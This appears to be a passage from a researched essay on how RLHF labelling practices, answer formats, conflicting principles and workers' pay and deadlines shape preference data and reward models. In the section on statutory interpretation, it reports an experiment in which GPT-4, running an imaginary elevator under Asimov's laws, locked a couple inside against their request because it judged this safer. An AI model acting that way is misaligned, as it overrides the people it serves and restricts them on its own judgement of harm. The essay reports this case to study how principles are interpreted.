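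They also note that most RLHF for chatbots compares single responses, where the two formulas hardly differ. The difference would matter more for long conversations. A chatbot that asks a clarifying question hasn't yet helped the user, so a labeller who judges immediate outcomes may mark it down, while one who judges the chatbot's decisions may rate it highly.

### What labellers think the model can do

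A labeller's choice can depend on how competent they think the system is. *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF* (Dandekar, Deshmukh and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a car that can take a short road along a cliff or a longer road inland. The cliff road is better for a perfect driver. If labellers choose it because they assume perfect driving, but the trained car sometimes swerves, the car will have learned from their labels to take the road where swerving is fatal.

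To test whether such beliefs affect choices, the researchers showed some participants a video of a simulated car driving well and others a video of it drifting across lanes and crashing. A control group saw neither. Everyone then compared 15 pairs of new videos, all showing legal driving. In each pair, one car saved time and the other left more margin for error. The researchers recruited 259 people, removed those who failed attention and quality checks, and analysed 46 in each group.

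People who had watched the crashes chose the cautious driving more often than people who had watched the good driving (p = 0.015). The effect was small. If you picked one person at random from each group, the probability that the one who saw the crashes leaned more towards caution would be 31 percentage points higher than the probability of the reverse. Neither group differed significantly from the control group, and the researchers counted only answers given with extreme confidence. The experiment is therefore decent evidence that beliefs about competence can change labels, but it provides little evidence of how much those beliefs distort an ordinary labeller's answers.

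The researchers used a simulation to estimate how a wrong belief about an agent's rate of random moves affects its score. They trained the agent to cross a grid with a cliff, using artificial labels that assumed a certain rate. An agent that made no random moves averaged 7.92 with labels that assumed the correct rate, and at most 3.49 with labels that assumed some random moves. An agent that moved at random half the time averaged −7.36 with labels that assumed the correct rate and −8.45 with labels that assumed no random moves. But an agent with 10% random moves did better with labels that assumed none (3.11) than with labels that assumed the correct rate (1.47).

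They also proved a limit on the damage in a simplified case where labellers compare single actions without error. If a labeller misjudges the long-run value of one action by δ, the trained agent loses at most δ / (1 − γ), where γ is a number between 0 and 1 that sets how much future rewards count. When γ is 0.9, a misjudgement of one point can lead to a loss of up to ten.

Dandekar and colleagues recommend showing labellers representative samples of the current model's behaviour before they start, and updating the samples as training proceeds. A developer that showed only the model's best work could push labels in whatever direction it liked, which the researchers regard as manipulation. Nobody ran this experiment with chat responses, but labellers' beliefs about the model could plausibly affect their labels there too. A labeller who thinks a chatbot is reliable at long calculations may prefer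 a response that attempts the calculation, while one who has seen it make mistakes may prefer a response that sets up a spreadsheet.

Labellers may also answer differently if they believe their answers will train a system. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues cite earlier work in which people who believed this sometimes overrode their own judgement to teach the system a norm. A project that wants sincere personal opinions should describe the purpose of the labels carefully.

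### Examples in the guide

Examples help people apply a definition, but people also copy incidental features of the examples. In *Don't Blame the Annotator*, Parmar, Mishra and colleagues (2022) studied this in 14 benchmarks of language understanding. The workers wrote test questions rather than comparing responses, so the results apply to preference labelling only by analogy.

The researchers identified the most common word pattern in each guide's examples and counted how many of the workers' questions used it. On average, 72.7% of a guide's examples and 60.5% of the workers' questions contained the pattern. In a benchmark about the duration of events, all three examples used "how long", as did 87.6% of the test questions, although workers could have written "for how much time" or "what is the duration of". In five of the benchmarks, the pattern was more common in the workers' questions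 than in the examples.

Some tasks naturally invite certain wording, so these figures can't prove that the examples caused the repetition. The researchers therefore ran an experiment in which ten graduate students wrote questions from guides with and without examples. For the task on durations, 68% of questions used "how long" when the guide had examples and 38% when it didn't. For a task on working out whom a text refers to, 32% of questions used "what is the name" with examples and 8% without. Since 38% of the duration questions used "how long" even without examples, the task accounts for a good part of the repetition, but the examples clearly added to it.

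The habit also affected the models. When the researchers trained a smaller model only on questions with the common pattern, its average score was 24.5% lower on questions without that pattern. A larger model's average score was 8.3% lower.

Labellers can't copy an example's wording into a preference label, but they can favour responses that resemble the example's winner. If every good response in a guide has a friendly opening and a numbered list, labellers may start to treat the list as a sign of quality. Adding examples won't necessarily help, since the benchmarks where workers exaggerated the pattern already had fairly many. Parmar and colleagues suggest keeping a large, varied pool of examples and giving each worker a different random sample. Including pairs in which the plainer or shorter response wins would probably also help in a preference guide.

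### Rating one response or comparing two

Since developers can turn ratings of single responses into comparisons, it is tempting to treat the two formats as interchangeable.

In *Peering Through Preferences*, Bansal, Dang and Grover (2023) found that rating responses and comparing them in pairs often produced different preferences. Thirteen Mechanical Turk workers rated responses from 1 to 7, while 13 others compared the same responses in pairs, with "equal" as an option. Four workers labelled each item. When the researchers converted the ratings into choices, the two formats gave the same result for only 40.6% of 500 pairs.

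Most mismatches between ratings and comparisons involved a tie in one format and a winner in the other. The formats picked opposite winners for only about 14% of all pairs. Ties also account for some of the matches, though, and among pairs where both formats produced a winner, the formats picked opposite winners about a third of the time. The totals imply that chance alone would have produced a match for about 33% of all pairs, which puts kappa near 0.11. Different people did the rating and the comparing, which may explain some of the disagreement.

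Dsouza and Kovatchev (2025), in *Sources of Disagreement in Data for LLM Instruction Tuning*, removed that problem by giving both tasks to the same people. They took 720 pairs of responses from Anthropic's public data and recruited 33 people through a graduate computer science course. Each person rated individual responses from 1 to 5 and, at a different time, compared the same responses in pairs. The instructions were deliberately general and did not define "quality".

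People's comparisons matched their own ratings in 60% of cases. In another 28%, they had no preference in one format but picked a winner in the other. In the other 12%, they reversed themselves, rating one response higher but choosing the other. Two different people using the same format contradicted each other slightly more often, in 14% of cases with ratings and 19% with comparisons. Nobody did the same task twice, so we can't tell how many reversals came from the format and how many would have happened anyway on a second look.

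Neither ratings nor comparisons were clearly more reliable. Agreement between labellers (weighted kappa) was 0.48 for ratings and 0.43 for comparisons, which goes against the common belief that people compare more consistently than they rate. Most pairs that sharply divided labellers in one format did not do so in the other, so a project that discards "ambiguous" items may be discarding items that are ambiguous only in its chosen format.

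A labeller can rate one reply higher and then choose the other in a direct comparison, and this needn't be a mistake. Of the two replies about the dead dog's tablets, A is the two-line answer and B is the one with condolences and storage advice. A labeller who sees B alone compares it with some general idea of a good reply, finds it kind and complete, and gives it a 5. On its own, A seems correct but a little abrupt, and gets a 4. When the labeller sees them side by side, they notice that both give the same answer. B's extra sentences are now the only difference and start to look like padding, so the labeller picks A.

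Psychologists have known about such preference reversals since the early 1970s. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) relates them to the idea that people often construct a preference while answering, from whatever considerations stand out, instead of recalling one they already had. Rating responses makes different considerations stand out than comparing them does. On this account, both answers are real but partial evidence of what the labeller values, and neither should be called the true preference.

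Ordinary noise probably explains some reversals too. If two responses are nearly equal, a labeller might give one a 4 or a 5 depending on their mood. Bansal and colleagues found some support for this. The ratings of the two responses were 1.58 points apart on average when both formats gave the same winner, and 1.28 points apart when they gave opposite winners. This difference is not large, so near-ties are unlikely to be the only cause.

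They also asked workers to explain a few of their answers. In one case, workers comparing two responses preferred the dense one because the other was dull, while workers rating the responses marked the dense one down for its density and for not following the instructions. The paper's abstract describes the opposite tendency, with raters favouring dense responses and comparers favouring accuracy. The formats seem to have changed what people paid attention to, though the change may not always go the same way.

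The answer format can change which model looks best. Bansal and colleagues trained one reward model on ratings from GPT-3.5 and another on its comparisons, then used each to pick the best of 64 responses from a small chatbot. They measured the win rate, which is how often people preferred these picks to responses from an older OpenAI model. When people judged by comparing, the reward model trained on comparisons raised the win rate by 11.2 points and the one trained on ratings raised it by 5.3. When people judged by rating, the gains were 4.3 and 5 points respectively, so the comparison-trained model lost its advantage. A team that trains and tests with the same format may overestimate its progress.

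The annotation interface can also affect labels, though the evidence is thinner. Gooding, Werner and Cărbune (2023), in *A Pilot Study on Annotation Interfaces for Summary Comparisons*, studied six trained labellers at Google who had spent six months choosing the best of five summaries. The researchers asked what annoyed them about the tool and built a new one with more readable text and a feature that highlighted every occurrence of a chosen word. With the new tool, average agreement fell from a kappa of 0.59 to 0.46.

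The new tool may not have caused the drop in kappa, because the researchers also changed the task, letting labellers rank as many of the top summaries as they liked, and used a new batch of 500 documents. Kappa recovered to 0.52 over the last 100 labels, which suggests unfamiliarity was part of the problem. All six labellers said the highlighting was useful, but one never used it. Gooding and colleagues suspect that people may praise a tool to please their employer, so a team that wants to know whether an interface helps should look at how labellers use it.

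### Rewriting a vague question

Suppose a user writes, "I failed my driving test again. What should I do before the next one?" One response gives a two-week practice plan. The other reassures the user that many people need several attempts and suggests talking to an instructor. Labellers must answer the question, "Which response is more helpful?"

The developer first has to decide what "helpful" means. Ghafouri and colleagues point out that one labeller may take it to mean informative, another emotionally supportive and a third actionable. Asking the same person twice won't reveal this disagreement, because someone who always reads "helpful" as "informative" will give consistent answers. A developer that wants advice people can act on could ask, "Which response gives more useful practical advice?"

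This wording still doesn't specify who the response should be useful to. A labeller who has driven for 20 years might find the practice plan obvious. If labellers should judge by the user's needs, the question could be, "Which response would be of more practical use to the person who wrote the message?"

A third response might ask which mistakes the examiner recorded. It contains no advice yet, so labellers who focus on the immediate outcome will mark it down. But the developer may think a good instructor would ask this question. The vehicle game experiments suggest that this difference in focus can change people's choices, so the guide could add, "If a response asks a question first, judge whether asking was a good decision."

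Another response might end by offering to send a reminder to practise on Sunday. A labeller will see this as a useful service if they believe the chatbot can do it, and as a false promise if they know it can't. One sentence telling labellers what the chatbot can do means they don't have to guess.

If the developer also has a rule against encouraging illegal driving, it should show labellers the rule and ask separately whether the response breaks it, so that they don't have to weigh a breach against good advice in a single answer. Asking only whether the response mentions driving without an instructor would probably flag harmless replies, including those that warn against it.

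A comparison format suits a reward model that learns from pairs. The options should include "about the same", since otherwise labellers have to pick a winner between responses they can't tell apart. However, a project may then pay for labels it can't use. Bansal and colleagues, for example, had to drop ties before training on comparisons because their method couldn't learn from them. Dropping ties still seems better than training on arbitrary choices.

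The revised question looks like this:

> Which response would be of more practical use to the person who wrote the message? If a response asks a question first, judge whether asking was a good decision. The chatbot cannot book tests or send reminders.
>
> A is much better / A is slightly better / About the same / B is slightly better / B is much better
>
> For each response separately: does it break the rule shown below on encouraging illegal driving? Yes / No

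The examples shown beside the question should vary in form. If a practice plan wins in every example, labellers may learn to reward anything that looks like a plan, so a short paragraph should beat a long list in at least one of them.

The developer should then give the old and new versions to similar groups of labellers, with the same small batch of items, and read the pairs on which the answers changed. People's answers can expose a problem that was not apparent from the wording, as happened with "Which path do you prefer to start with?"

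## What labellers do when the rules conflict or are silent

Even a guide with a clear question and varied examples leaves some pairs of responses unsettled. Suppose labellers must reward helpful answers and mark down anything that sounds like official legal advice. A user asks whether they can stop paying rent because the landlord hasn't fixed the heating. One response explains how tenants can lawfully withhold rent, and the other gives only the number of a tenants' advice service. The labeller has to decide which instruction matters more.

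Researchers use the term "discretion" for the freedom labellers have to decide when the rules conflict or don't cover a case. *AI Alignment at Your Discretion* (Buyl, Khalaf and colleagues, 2025) compares it with the discretion of judges and develops a way to measure how labellers use it.

### Labellers and judges

Judges also apply general language to cases its writers didn't foresee. Buyl and colleagues borrow a distinction from the legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin between rules, which either apply to a case or don't, and principles, which a judge has to weigh against each other. A ban on naming doses is a rule. "Be helpful" and "avoid harm" are principles, and a labeller whose guide only lists them has to decide how much weight to give each one.

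Razeghi (2026), in *Principles Do Not Apply Themselves*, makes a similar argument from hermeneutics, the study of interpretation. Even a clearly stated principle leaves open which facts matter, how broadly to read it and how to weigh it against others. In the rent case, a labeller might wonder whether it matters that the tenant has a baby, or whether explaining a published law counts as legal advice. A longer guide could answer both questions, but someone would then have to interpret the new rules. Buyl and colleagues describe a related trade-off. Adding principles covers more pairs but creates more conflicts, while narrowing them removes some conflicts but covers fewer pairs.

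Putting the principles in a strict order doesn't solve this either. In *Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence*, He, Nadeem and colleagues (2025) gave GPT-4 control of an imaginary elevator under Isaac Asimov's Three Laws of Robotics, which rank preventing harm to people above obeying them. A couple asked to go to the lobby, but an earlier passenger had mentioned a deadly virus and a lockdown. GPT-4 locked the couple in the elevator for their safety. When told that some time had passed, it let them out, reasoning that holding them longer would do more harm than good. The order of the laws was clear throughout, but GPT-4 still had to decide what counted as harm.

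Courts also face rules that conflict or are silent, but they have more ways to limit the problem. They follow earlier rulings, use standard conventions for reading statutes (canons) and answer to higher courts. Most labelling projects have little of this. Judges usually publish their reasons. A labeller clicks a button, and standard training uses only the label, even if the project also collects a sentence of explanation. One labeller's decision doesn't bind the next, who probably never sees it, and the user who asked the question can't appeal. Buyl and colleagues also point out that precedent builds up case by case, which leaves time to correct mistakes, while a trained model can repeat a labelling habit across millions of conversations as soon as a company releases it.

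Some projects have rough equivalents of precedent and review. *PKU-SafeRLHF* (Ji, Hong et al., 2024) describes a safety dataset from Peking University whose labellers had a handbook explaining how to treat contentious cases. GPT-4 inspected 20% of each batch, human inspectors then checked 10%, and researchers checked another 5 to 10%. Batches that failed GPT-4's inspection went back for relabelling. The review was more like supervision than an appeal, because the final check was whether the labels matched the researchers' standards, and nobody argued the labeller's side.

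The comparison also assumes that labellers should all apply the same law, which suits prescriptive labelling. But some projects hire people for their own views, or for knowledge the designers lack. Labellers on those projects are meant to use discretion, so it would be odd to call their answers arbitrary because they don't follow a list.

### Sorting pairs into consensus, conflict and indifference

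Buyl and colleagues start with a list of principles and a pair of responses. For each principle separately, a judge decides which response fits it better, or that neither does. The pair then falls into one of three groups:

- **Consensus:** at least one principle favours a response, and no principle favours the other.
- **Conflict:** at least one principle favours each response.
- **Indifference:** no principle favours either response.

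The rent question can produce all three, depending on the responses. The example below is invented and uses three principles.

| Response A | Response B | Be helpful | Avoid harm | Don't give professional advice | Group |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Yes, just stop paying." | "You could be evicted for that, so ask a tenants' service first." | B | B | B | Consensus |
| Explains how to withhold rent lawfully | Gives only the number of a tenants' service | A | Neither | B | Conflict |
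| "Your landlord has to fix it." | "Fixing it is your landlord's job." | Neither | Neither | Neither | Indifference |

A pair counts as a consensus for A even if only one principle favours A and the rest are silent.

The labeller's choices come in only after the sorting. Discretion arbitrariness is how often the labeller goes against a consensus:

arbitrariness = consensus pairs on which the labeller chose the other response / consensus pairs on which the labeller chose a response

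Suppose a labeller labels 100 pairs, of which 50 are consensus pairs, 28 are indifference pairs and 22 are conflict pairs. If the labeller goes against the consensus on 10 of the 50, arbitrariness is 20%. Someone who tossed a coin would score about 50%.

Principle supremacy is how often labellers pick the response that one principle favours when another principle favours the other response. To keep the arithmetic simple, suppose each of the 22 conflicts involves only two principles.

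| Conflict | Number of pairs | Wins for the first principle | Supremacy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Avoid harm against be helpful | 10 | 8 | 0.80 |
| Be helpful against no professional advice | 5 | 3 | 0.60 |
| Avoid harm against no professional advice | 7 | 6 | 0.86 |

With 21 principles there are 210 such comparisons, which is too many to take in at a glance. Buyl and colleagues therefore give each principle a single number, its priority weight w, using the same formula that turns reward scores into probabilities:

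P(labeller sides with c over d) = sigmoid(w(c) − w(d))

Here c and d are two conflicting principles. The difference between their weights is the natural logarithm of p / (1 − p), where p is the rate at which one beats the other. "Avoid harm" beats "be helpful" 80% of the time, so their weights differ by ln(0.80 / 0.20), or 1.39. "Be helpful" beats "no professional advice" 60% of the time, a difference of ln(0.60 / 0.40), or 0.41. Only differences matter, so we can set the weight of "no professional advice" to 0, which makes "be helpful" 0.41 and "avoid harm" 1.80. These weights predict that "avoid harm" will beat "no professional advice" 86% of the time, which matches the table.

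Real choices rarely fit a single set of weights exactly. If "avoid harm" had won only four of its seven conflicts with "no professional advice", no set of weights would reproduce all three rates. The fitting procedure then finds the weights that come closest, giving more influence to the conflicts that occur most often. A principle that never loses gets an infinitely high weight, and Buyl and colleagues call it absolute.

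The last measure, discretion discrepancy, is roughly the share of principle pairs that two rankings put in opposite orders. If a model ranks "be helpful" above "avoid harm" but otherwise agrees with the labeller in the example, it reverses one of the three pairs, so the discrepancy is 33%. Identical rankings score 0%, exact opposites score 100%, and a randomly shuffled ranking scores about 50% on average.

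### What the measurements found

Buyl and colleagues applied these measures to 2,354 test pairs from the harmlessness part of Anthropic's 2022 data and 16,422 from PKU-SafeRLHF. Their principles were 21 short statements from Collective Constitutional AI, such as "The AI should not say racist or sexist things." They used GPT-4o to judge which response each principle favoured. They presented each pair in both orders and dropped the cases where the order changed the answer (0.7% in Anthropic's data and 3% in PKU's).

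Principles conflicted in 15 to 20% of pairs. In the rest, they either agreed or favoured neither response. Each principle favoured neither response in more than half of the pairs in both datasets. In one conflict, a user wanted to convince a friend to become an atheist. The human-preferred response brought up how belief in God might be good for the friend, which GPT-4o judged to fit "balance both sides" and "avoid harm". The rejected response asked how the user wanted to persuade the friend, which fitted "be helpful" and "be obedient".

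When there was a consensus, the human labels went against it 28.9% of the time in Anthropic's data and 14.4% in PKU's. PKU's separate labels for helpfulness went against the consensus 20.0% of the time, and those for safety 14.0%.

In Anthropic's data, the principles that won most consistently were rejecting conspiracy theories, avoiding racism and sexism, and rejecting cruelty. Helpfulness, obedience and free speech ranked low. No principle won every conflict, which Buyl and colleagues took as a sign that "the human annotator" used all the latitude available. But the dataset combines the judgments of many people. If 60% of labellers always put safety first and 40% always put helpfulness first, safety would win 60% of the conflicts between the two, even though each labeller was consistent.

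Buyl and colleagues then ran the same tests on reward models and language models. The table shows how often each model went against a consensus, and how far its ranking of the principles differed from the one fitted to the general human labels.

| Source of the choices | Against consensus, Anthropic | Against consensus, PKU | Ranking discrepancy, Anthropic | Ranking discrepancy, PKU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
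| Human labels | 28.9% | 14.4% | 0% | 0% |
| Reward model based on Llama-3 8B | 21.8% | 13.6% | 14.3% | 15.9% |
| Reward model based on Mistral-7B | 22.9% | 13.1% | 20.5% | 16.1% |
| Llama-3 8B before RLHF | 66.1% | 48.2% | 69.0% | 51.3% |
| Llama-3 8B after RLHF | 67.3% | 50.3% | 71.2% | 51.9% |
| Mistral-7B before RLHF | 8.0% | 58.7% | 39.1% | 42.3% |
| Mistral-7B after RLHF | 9.1% | 60.1% | 43.9% | 48.2% |
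| DeepSeek-V3 | 15.6% | 7.7% | 52.8% | 16.1% |
| GPT-4o | 0.7% | 0.9% | 35.1% | 25.1% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 9.3% | 6.9% | 36.6% | 22.2% |

The reward models reproduced the human ranking of principles fairly well. The Llama-3 reward model ordered about 30 of the 210 pairs of principles (14%) differently from the labels in Anthropic's data. The most downloaded public reward models, which had also been trained on other data, differed on more pairs, 28.4% for Anthropic's data and 36.3% for PKU's.

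But the priorities didn't seem to pass from the reward models to the language models. RLHF should have moved Llama-3 and Mistral towards the human ranking, but their discrepancies rose slightly, by less than the measurement uncertainty. Buyl and colleagues conclude that transferring human discretion from a reward model to a language model is still an open problem.

I would hesitate to lean on the Llama-3 and Mistral figures.

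On Anthropic's data, Llama-3 went against the consensus about two-thirds of the time, which is worse than chance and suggests that the model had trouble with the task or the answer format. Mistral did so 8% of the time on one dataset and 59% on the other, although the paper's text reports rates above half for both models. The standard errors suggest that each model chose a response on at most about 230 of the roughly 1,200 consensus pairs in Anthropic's data.

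Another problem is that RLHF trained these models to write responses, but the test required them to choose between two existing ones. A model could learn to write more cautiously without getting any better at choosing. Razeghi raises this problem for all tests on fixed responses. Such tests can't show how often a chatbot asks a clarifying question, refuses or softens an answer, which are some of the main ways it applies a principle. He proves an upper limit on the gap between a model's average error on fixed responses and on its own responses. The limit depends on how much the two sets of responses differ, but it doesn't show that the gap is large in practice.

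Buyl and colleagues give a simpler explanation for GPT-4o's tiny rates. GPT-4o had also judged what each principle favoured, so the rates mostly reflect its agreement with its own judgements. All of these models are now old, so the figures are weak evidence about current ones.

### Did the labellers really depart from principle?

Buyl and colleagues read the 28.9% as evidence that labellers often use their power arbitrarily, and they compare current practice to a "kangaroo court". The figure alone is not enough to establish arbitrariness, because it combines real departures from principle with at least three other things.

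The most basic problem is that no labeller had seen the 21 principles, which came from a later project. Anthropic's workers picked the more harmful of two responses using their own idea of harm, and the dataset treats the other response as preferred. *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms* (2022) describes harm as a complex and subjective concept.

A worker could therefore answer the question correctly and still count as arbitrary. In one of the paper's examples, a user with no work experience wants to invent some for a résumé. One response offers to help fix the résumé, and GPT-4o judged that this response fit "be helpful" and "be non-threatening". Two other principles favoured the other response, so the pair was a conflict. If those two principles had favoured neither response, the pair would have been a consensus for helping, and a worker who thought helping with a fake résumé was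 more harmful would have gone against that consensus.

The same problem affects the ranking of principles. Freedom of expression ranked below guidelines such as "be helpful", which Buyl and colleagues call a flagrant example of poor priorities. But they used a statement that the AI should protect free speech "even when confronted with potentially harmful or offensive content", and labellers asked to identify the more harmful response were bound to side against that fairly often.

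PKU's labellers had a different detailed guide. For the helpfulness label, Ji and colleagues told them to judge accuracy, information and instruction-following, and to treat safety separately. In one of the guide's examples, the shorter of two sets of instructions for stealing corporate secrets counts as better because it gives the same information in fewer words. Some of the 20.0% for helpfulness may therefore come from labellers following the guide. *CourtGuard* (2026), which tests a system for judging safety under different policies, provides further evidence that labels depend on the rules. It judged PKU's responses under another set of rules, and the labels that flipped were mostly for borderline responses that stated potentially harmful facts in a neutral way.

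Another possible source of error is GPT-4o. In one pair, a user asks whether government officials face the same traffic rules as everyone else. One response says they probably do and suggests checking the law. The other says the rules for officials are at least as strict, but that officials may end up evaluating their own conduct. GPT-4o picked the first response as the one favoured by "support democracy". That choice is defensible, but so is the opposite one, because the second response warns about a lack of accountability.

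He and colleagues found that models often interpreted the same rule differently. They had five open models judge whether responses in real conversations complied with 56 rules adapted from Anthropic's published principles for Claude. For 20 of the rules, the models' verdicts were not unanimous in more than half of the conversations. For the rule that a response must "indicate a desire solely for humanity's benefit", they were not unanimous in over 85%.

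These figures may understate the models' reliability, because one dissenter breaks a consensus of five. If each model independently gave the unusual answer 13% of the time, the group would split on about half of the conversations. The models were also smaller than GPT-4o and judged single responses instead of pairs. Still, the experiment shows that a model's verdict on a vague principle is one reading among several. Telling all the models to interpret a rule in the same way, such as narrowly, usually reduced their disagreement on the five most disputed rules.

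Even a moderate error rate in the judge could inflate the result considerably. Suppose labellers depart from a consensus 10% of the time, and GPT-4o independently picks the wrong side 20% of the time. The measured departure rate would be 26%, made up of 8% from departures that GPT-4o judged correctly (10% × 80%) and 18% from faithful labels that it judged wrongly (90% × 20%). Less than a third of the measured departures would be real. Nobody has measured GPT-4o's error rate on these principles, so the 20% is only an illustration.

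Ordinary mistakes could also explain much of the figure. In *BeaverTails* (2023), an earlier dataset related to PKU-SafeRLHF, crowdworkers agreed with each other on only 60.91% of harmlessness preferences. If each pair had one right answer and every worker chose wrongly at random 27% of the time, two workers would agree on about 61% of pairs. Their labels would also contradict a consensus that was always right 27% of the time, even though nobody had rejected a principle. Mistakes are probably rarer on consensus pairs, which should be easier than average. Bai and colleagues also excluded comparisons where workers expressed only the weakest preference, so near-ties should explain less of Anthropic's figure than they otherwise would.

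The reward models disagreed with the consensus in Anthropic's data about 22% of the time, compared with 28.9% for the labels they were trained on. Training tends to average out random errors, so part of the labellers' 28.9% is probably noise. The remaining 22% could reflect a consistent preference among the labellers, a consistent misreading by GPT-4o, or the reward models' own mistakes.

PKU's labellers may not have been more principled than Anthropic's, even though their rate was half as high. Their guide, training and inspections may well have helped, but they also saw GPT-4's suggested labels and analysis while they worked. GPT-4 and GPT-4o come from the same company and may apply principles in similar ways, which would lower the measured rate whatever the labellers thought.

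Buyl and colleagues acknowledge several of these limits. Neither dataset came with a complete list of the principles behind it, and compiling one was beyond the scope of their work, though they say their definitions would work with any list. They warn that using GPT-4o as the judge could reward agreement with GPT-4o over agreement with people, and that applying even a single principle, such as "reject cruelty", can require discretion. They studied only two datasets, both about safety, and expect a broader analysis to strengthen their findings. It could equally weaken them if the new labels came with the instructions that labellers used.

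The method is better than this first use of it. A developer could apply it to its own guide to learn which principles conflict most often and which ones labellers put first in practice. These objections also apply less to the conflict rate of 15 to 20% than to the arbitrariness rate, because the conflict rate depends on GPT-4o and the choice of principles but not on the labels.

### Data that would separate the causes

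A project could test how much the unfamiliar principles matter by randomly giving the list to half of its labellers. If those labellers went against the consensus much less often than the rest, many of the apparent departures would come from rules that labellers had never seen. Dataset publishers could also include the full guide, so that outside researchers could test labels against the right principles.

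To measure GPT-4o's errors as a judge, several people would need to read a sample of consensus pairs and decide, one principle at a time, which response each principle favours. Their disagreements with GPT-4o would give an estimate of its error rate, and their disagreements with each other would show which principles are too vague to judge reliably.

Collecting both kinds of judgement from the same labeller would be better still. *PrivacyAlign* (2026), a dataset about how AI agents handle personal information, comes close. Labellers tick whether each response leaks sensitive information and whether it misses something relevant. They then choose between the responses on a five-point scale, or mark the item as unsure, and explain their choice. They see an AI-written analysis only after submitting these answers. If a labeller ticks that A leaks information, finds no fault with B and still prefers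 A, researchers can tell without an outside judge that the choice conflicts with the labeller's own assessment.

The explanation may then show whether the labeller slipped or had a reason. *Maximizing Signal in Human-Model Preference Alignment* (2025) separates disagreements caused by inattention or unclear guidelines, which a project can fix, from those that come from people's beliefs and experience, which the project should record and study. A labeller who writes that the leaked detail was already public has found a gap in the guide. If the explanation favours the response the labeller rejected, they probably clicked the wrong button. Since explanations can be rationalisations, the same labeller should also judge some pairs again weeks later. They should make the same choice if it reflects a settled priority, but most random slips won't recur.

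Each label would also need an anonymous code for the person who made it. Without one, researchers can't tell whether every labeller is undecided between safety and helpfulness or whether two groups hold firm and opposite views.

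## How pay, time limits, review and AI suggestions change labels

Two labellers with the same guide and the same priorities can still record different choices if one is paid by the hour and the other by the task, or if only one sees an AI model's suggestion before choosing. Workers have described pressure from pay, deadlines and review. Their accounts can show that the pressure exists, but not how many labels it changes. Researchers have run controlled experiments on the effects of seeing AI suggestions and of knowing that one is training an AI, but the participants were not comparing chatbot responses.

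### The label a reviewer will accept

Suppose a labeller earns $2 for each comparison that a reviewer accepts and nothing for one that the reviewer rejects. The labeller is comparing a short response with a long one. They think the short one is better, but see a 70% chance that the reviewer would choose the long one. If the reviewer rejects every label they disagree with, the labeller can expect to earn an average of $0.60 by choosing the short response and $1.40 by choosing the long one. A labeller who needs the money will choose the long response while still thinking the short one is better.

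Pay per task also discourages careful reading. At $2 per accepted comparison, a labeller who spends five minutes on each finishes 12 an hour and earns $19.20 if the reviewer accepts 80% of them. At ten minutes each, the labeller would earn only $12 an hour even if the reviewer accepted everything. Careful work might still earn more over time if too many rejections led to suspension, but the threat of suspension gives the labeller even more reason to predict what the reviewer will accept.

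The reviewer may also be guessing what a senior reviewer or the client will accept. If so, everyone in the chain has a reason to prefer the label that is easiest to defend. Choosing a response for its extra facts is probably easier to defend than choosing one for its tact, though the incentive itself determines only whom the labeller tries to please.

When labellers try to predict the reviewer's choice, how much this matters depends on whose judgement the labels should express. If labellers are meant to apply the company's standard and reviewers know that standard well, predicting the reviewer's choice is close to what they were asked to do. If the project wants the labellers' own opinions, it will be paying many people for labels that record the tastes of a few reviewers.

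In *Ghost Workers in the AI Machine* (Alphabet Workers Union, 2025), some US data workers describe conditions that would create this incentive. The Alphabet Workers Union, part of the Communications Workers of America, produced the report with TechEquity, an advocacy group. The report presents its findings as matters that should concern policymakers, so its publishers have a stake in them. Between April and July 2025, they surveyed 160 workers and interviewed 15 of them. They recruited people through social media and worker networks, after testing the questionnaire on union members. People with a grievance were probably more likely to answer, and the sample included content moderators and writers as well as people who rate chatbots, so the percentages may not hold for all labellers.

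Only 14% of respondents said their employer had made the metrics for staying in good standing completely clear. Half called them somewhat unclear and 36% very unclear. Nearly a third (31%) had been suspended, and 88% of those were not paid during the suspension. A former worker for Outlier, a labelling platform, described being marked down on a business question by a reviewer with no expertise in business. Managers preferred workers to raise their average by doing more good tasks instead of appealing.

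Of the respondents, 26% said they received no pay for training time, rising to 56% among independent contractors. Workers who aren't paid to study the guide have a reason to skim it and learn the rest from rejections. If they do, they end up following the reviewer's habits. A Texas worker for the contractor GlobalLogic said raters had to reach 97% accuracy using documents that didn't cover the range of responses they saw. When the documents don't cover a response, "accuracy" can mean little more than matching whoever checks the work.

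According to the report's summary, 87% of respondents regularly get tasks they lack adequate training for, but that figure seems to include everyone who didn't answer "never". About 46% said it happened several times a week or more.

A project can check whether reviewers influence labels by assigning reviewers to labellers at random. If labellers who share a reviewer agree with each other more than with other labellers, they are probably learning that reviewer's preferences. The project can also pick items at random and tell labellers in advance that nobody will review those items. If the longer response wins 64% of reviewed comparisons and 55% of the others, review is probably raising its win rate. Labellers may take less care when nobody checks their work, so the project should also compare their accuracy on gold items in the two sets.

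### Working against the clock

Many vendors set an "average estimated time" for each task. In the union survey, 69% of respondents had to meet such times, and more than half of that group said the times were often too short for accurate work. A worker for the vendor Telus said they might get five minutes to check a YouTube video that could last three hours, and would receive five minutes' pay if they took ten. The former Outlier worker said that on some projects, tasks expired after a maximum time and labellers then received nothing, even if they had worked for an hour.

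In another task, workers had two hours to provoke an AI model into misbehaving and were paid only if they succeeded. With five minutes left, a worker has a strong reason to count a doubtful response as misbehavior. This would bias the labels toward misbehavior, because the pay rule gives no one a reason to err the other way. A project could check whether reports of misbehavior cluster just before the limit, and whether people without a deadline agree with the late reports.

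Time limits can also change which items get labelled. More than 60% of respondents said they at least occasionally skipped a task or passed it on because the time was too short, and 33% did so frequently every week. Suppose labellers agree 85% of the time on a project's 70 easy items and 60% of the time on its 30 hard ones, so overall agreement is 77.5%. If they skip 20 of the hard items, agreement on the rest rises to about 82%. The project's quality figures then look better, although nobody's judgement has improved and the reward model learns less about the hard cases.

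Google used to encourage raters to skip specialised content they lacked the expertise to judge, but according to AWU-CWA and TechEquity, in late 2024 it began encouraging them to rate the parts they understood. This probably leads to fewer skipped items and more guesses.

Completion times that cluster just below the limit, and skip rates that rise with response length, suggest that people stop reading because they are running out of time. To test whether this makes the labels worse, a project could give a random group twice as long at the same hourly pay. If the extra time mainly changes choices where an error appears late in a long response, labellers under the normal limit probably weren't reaching the end.

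### Labellers who use AI or stop trying

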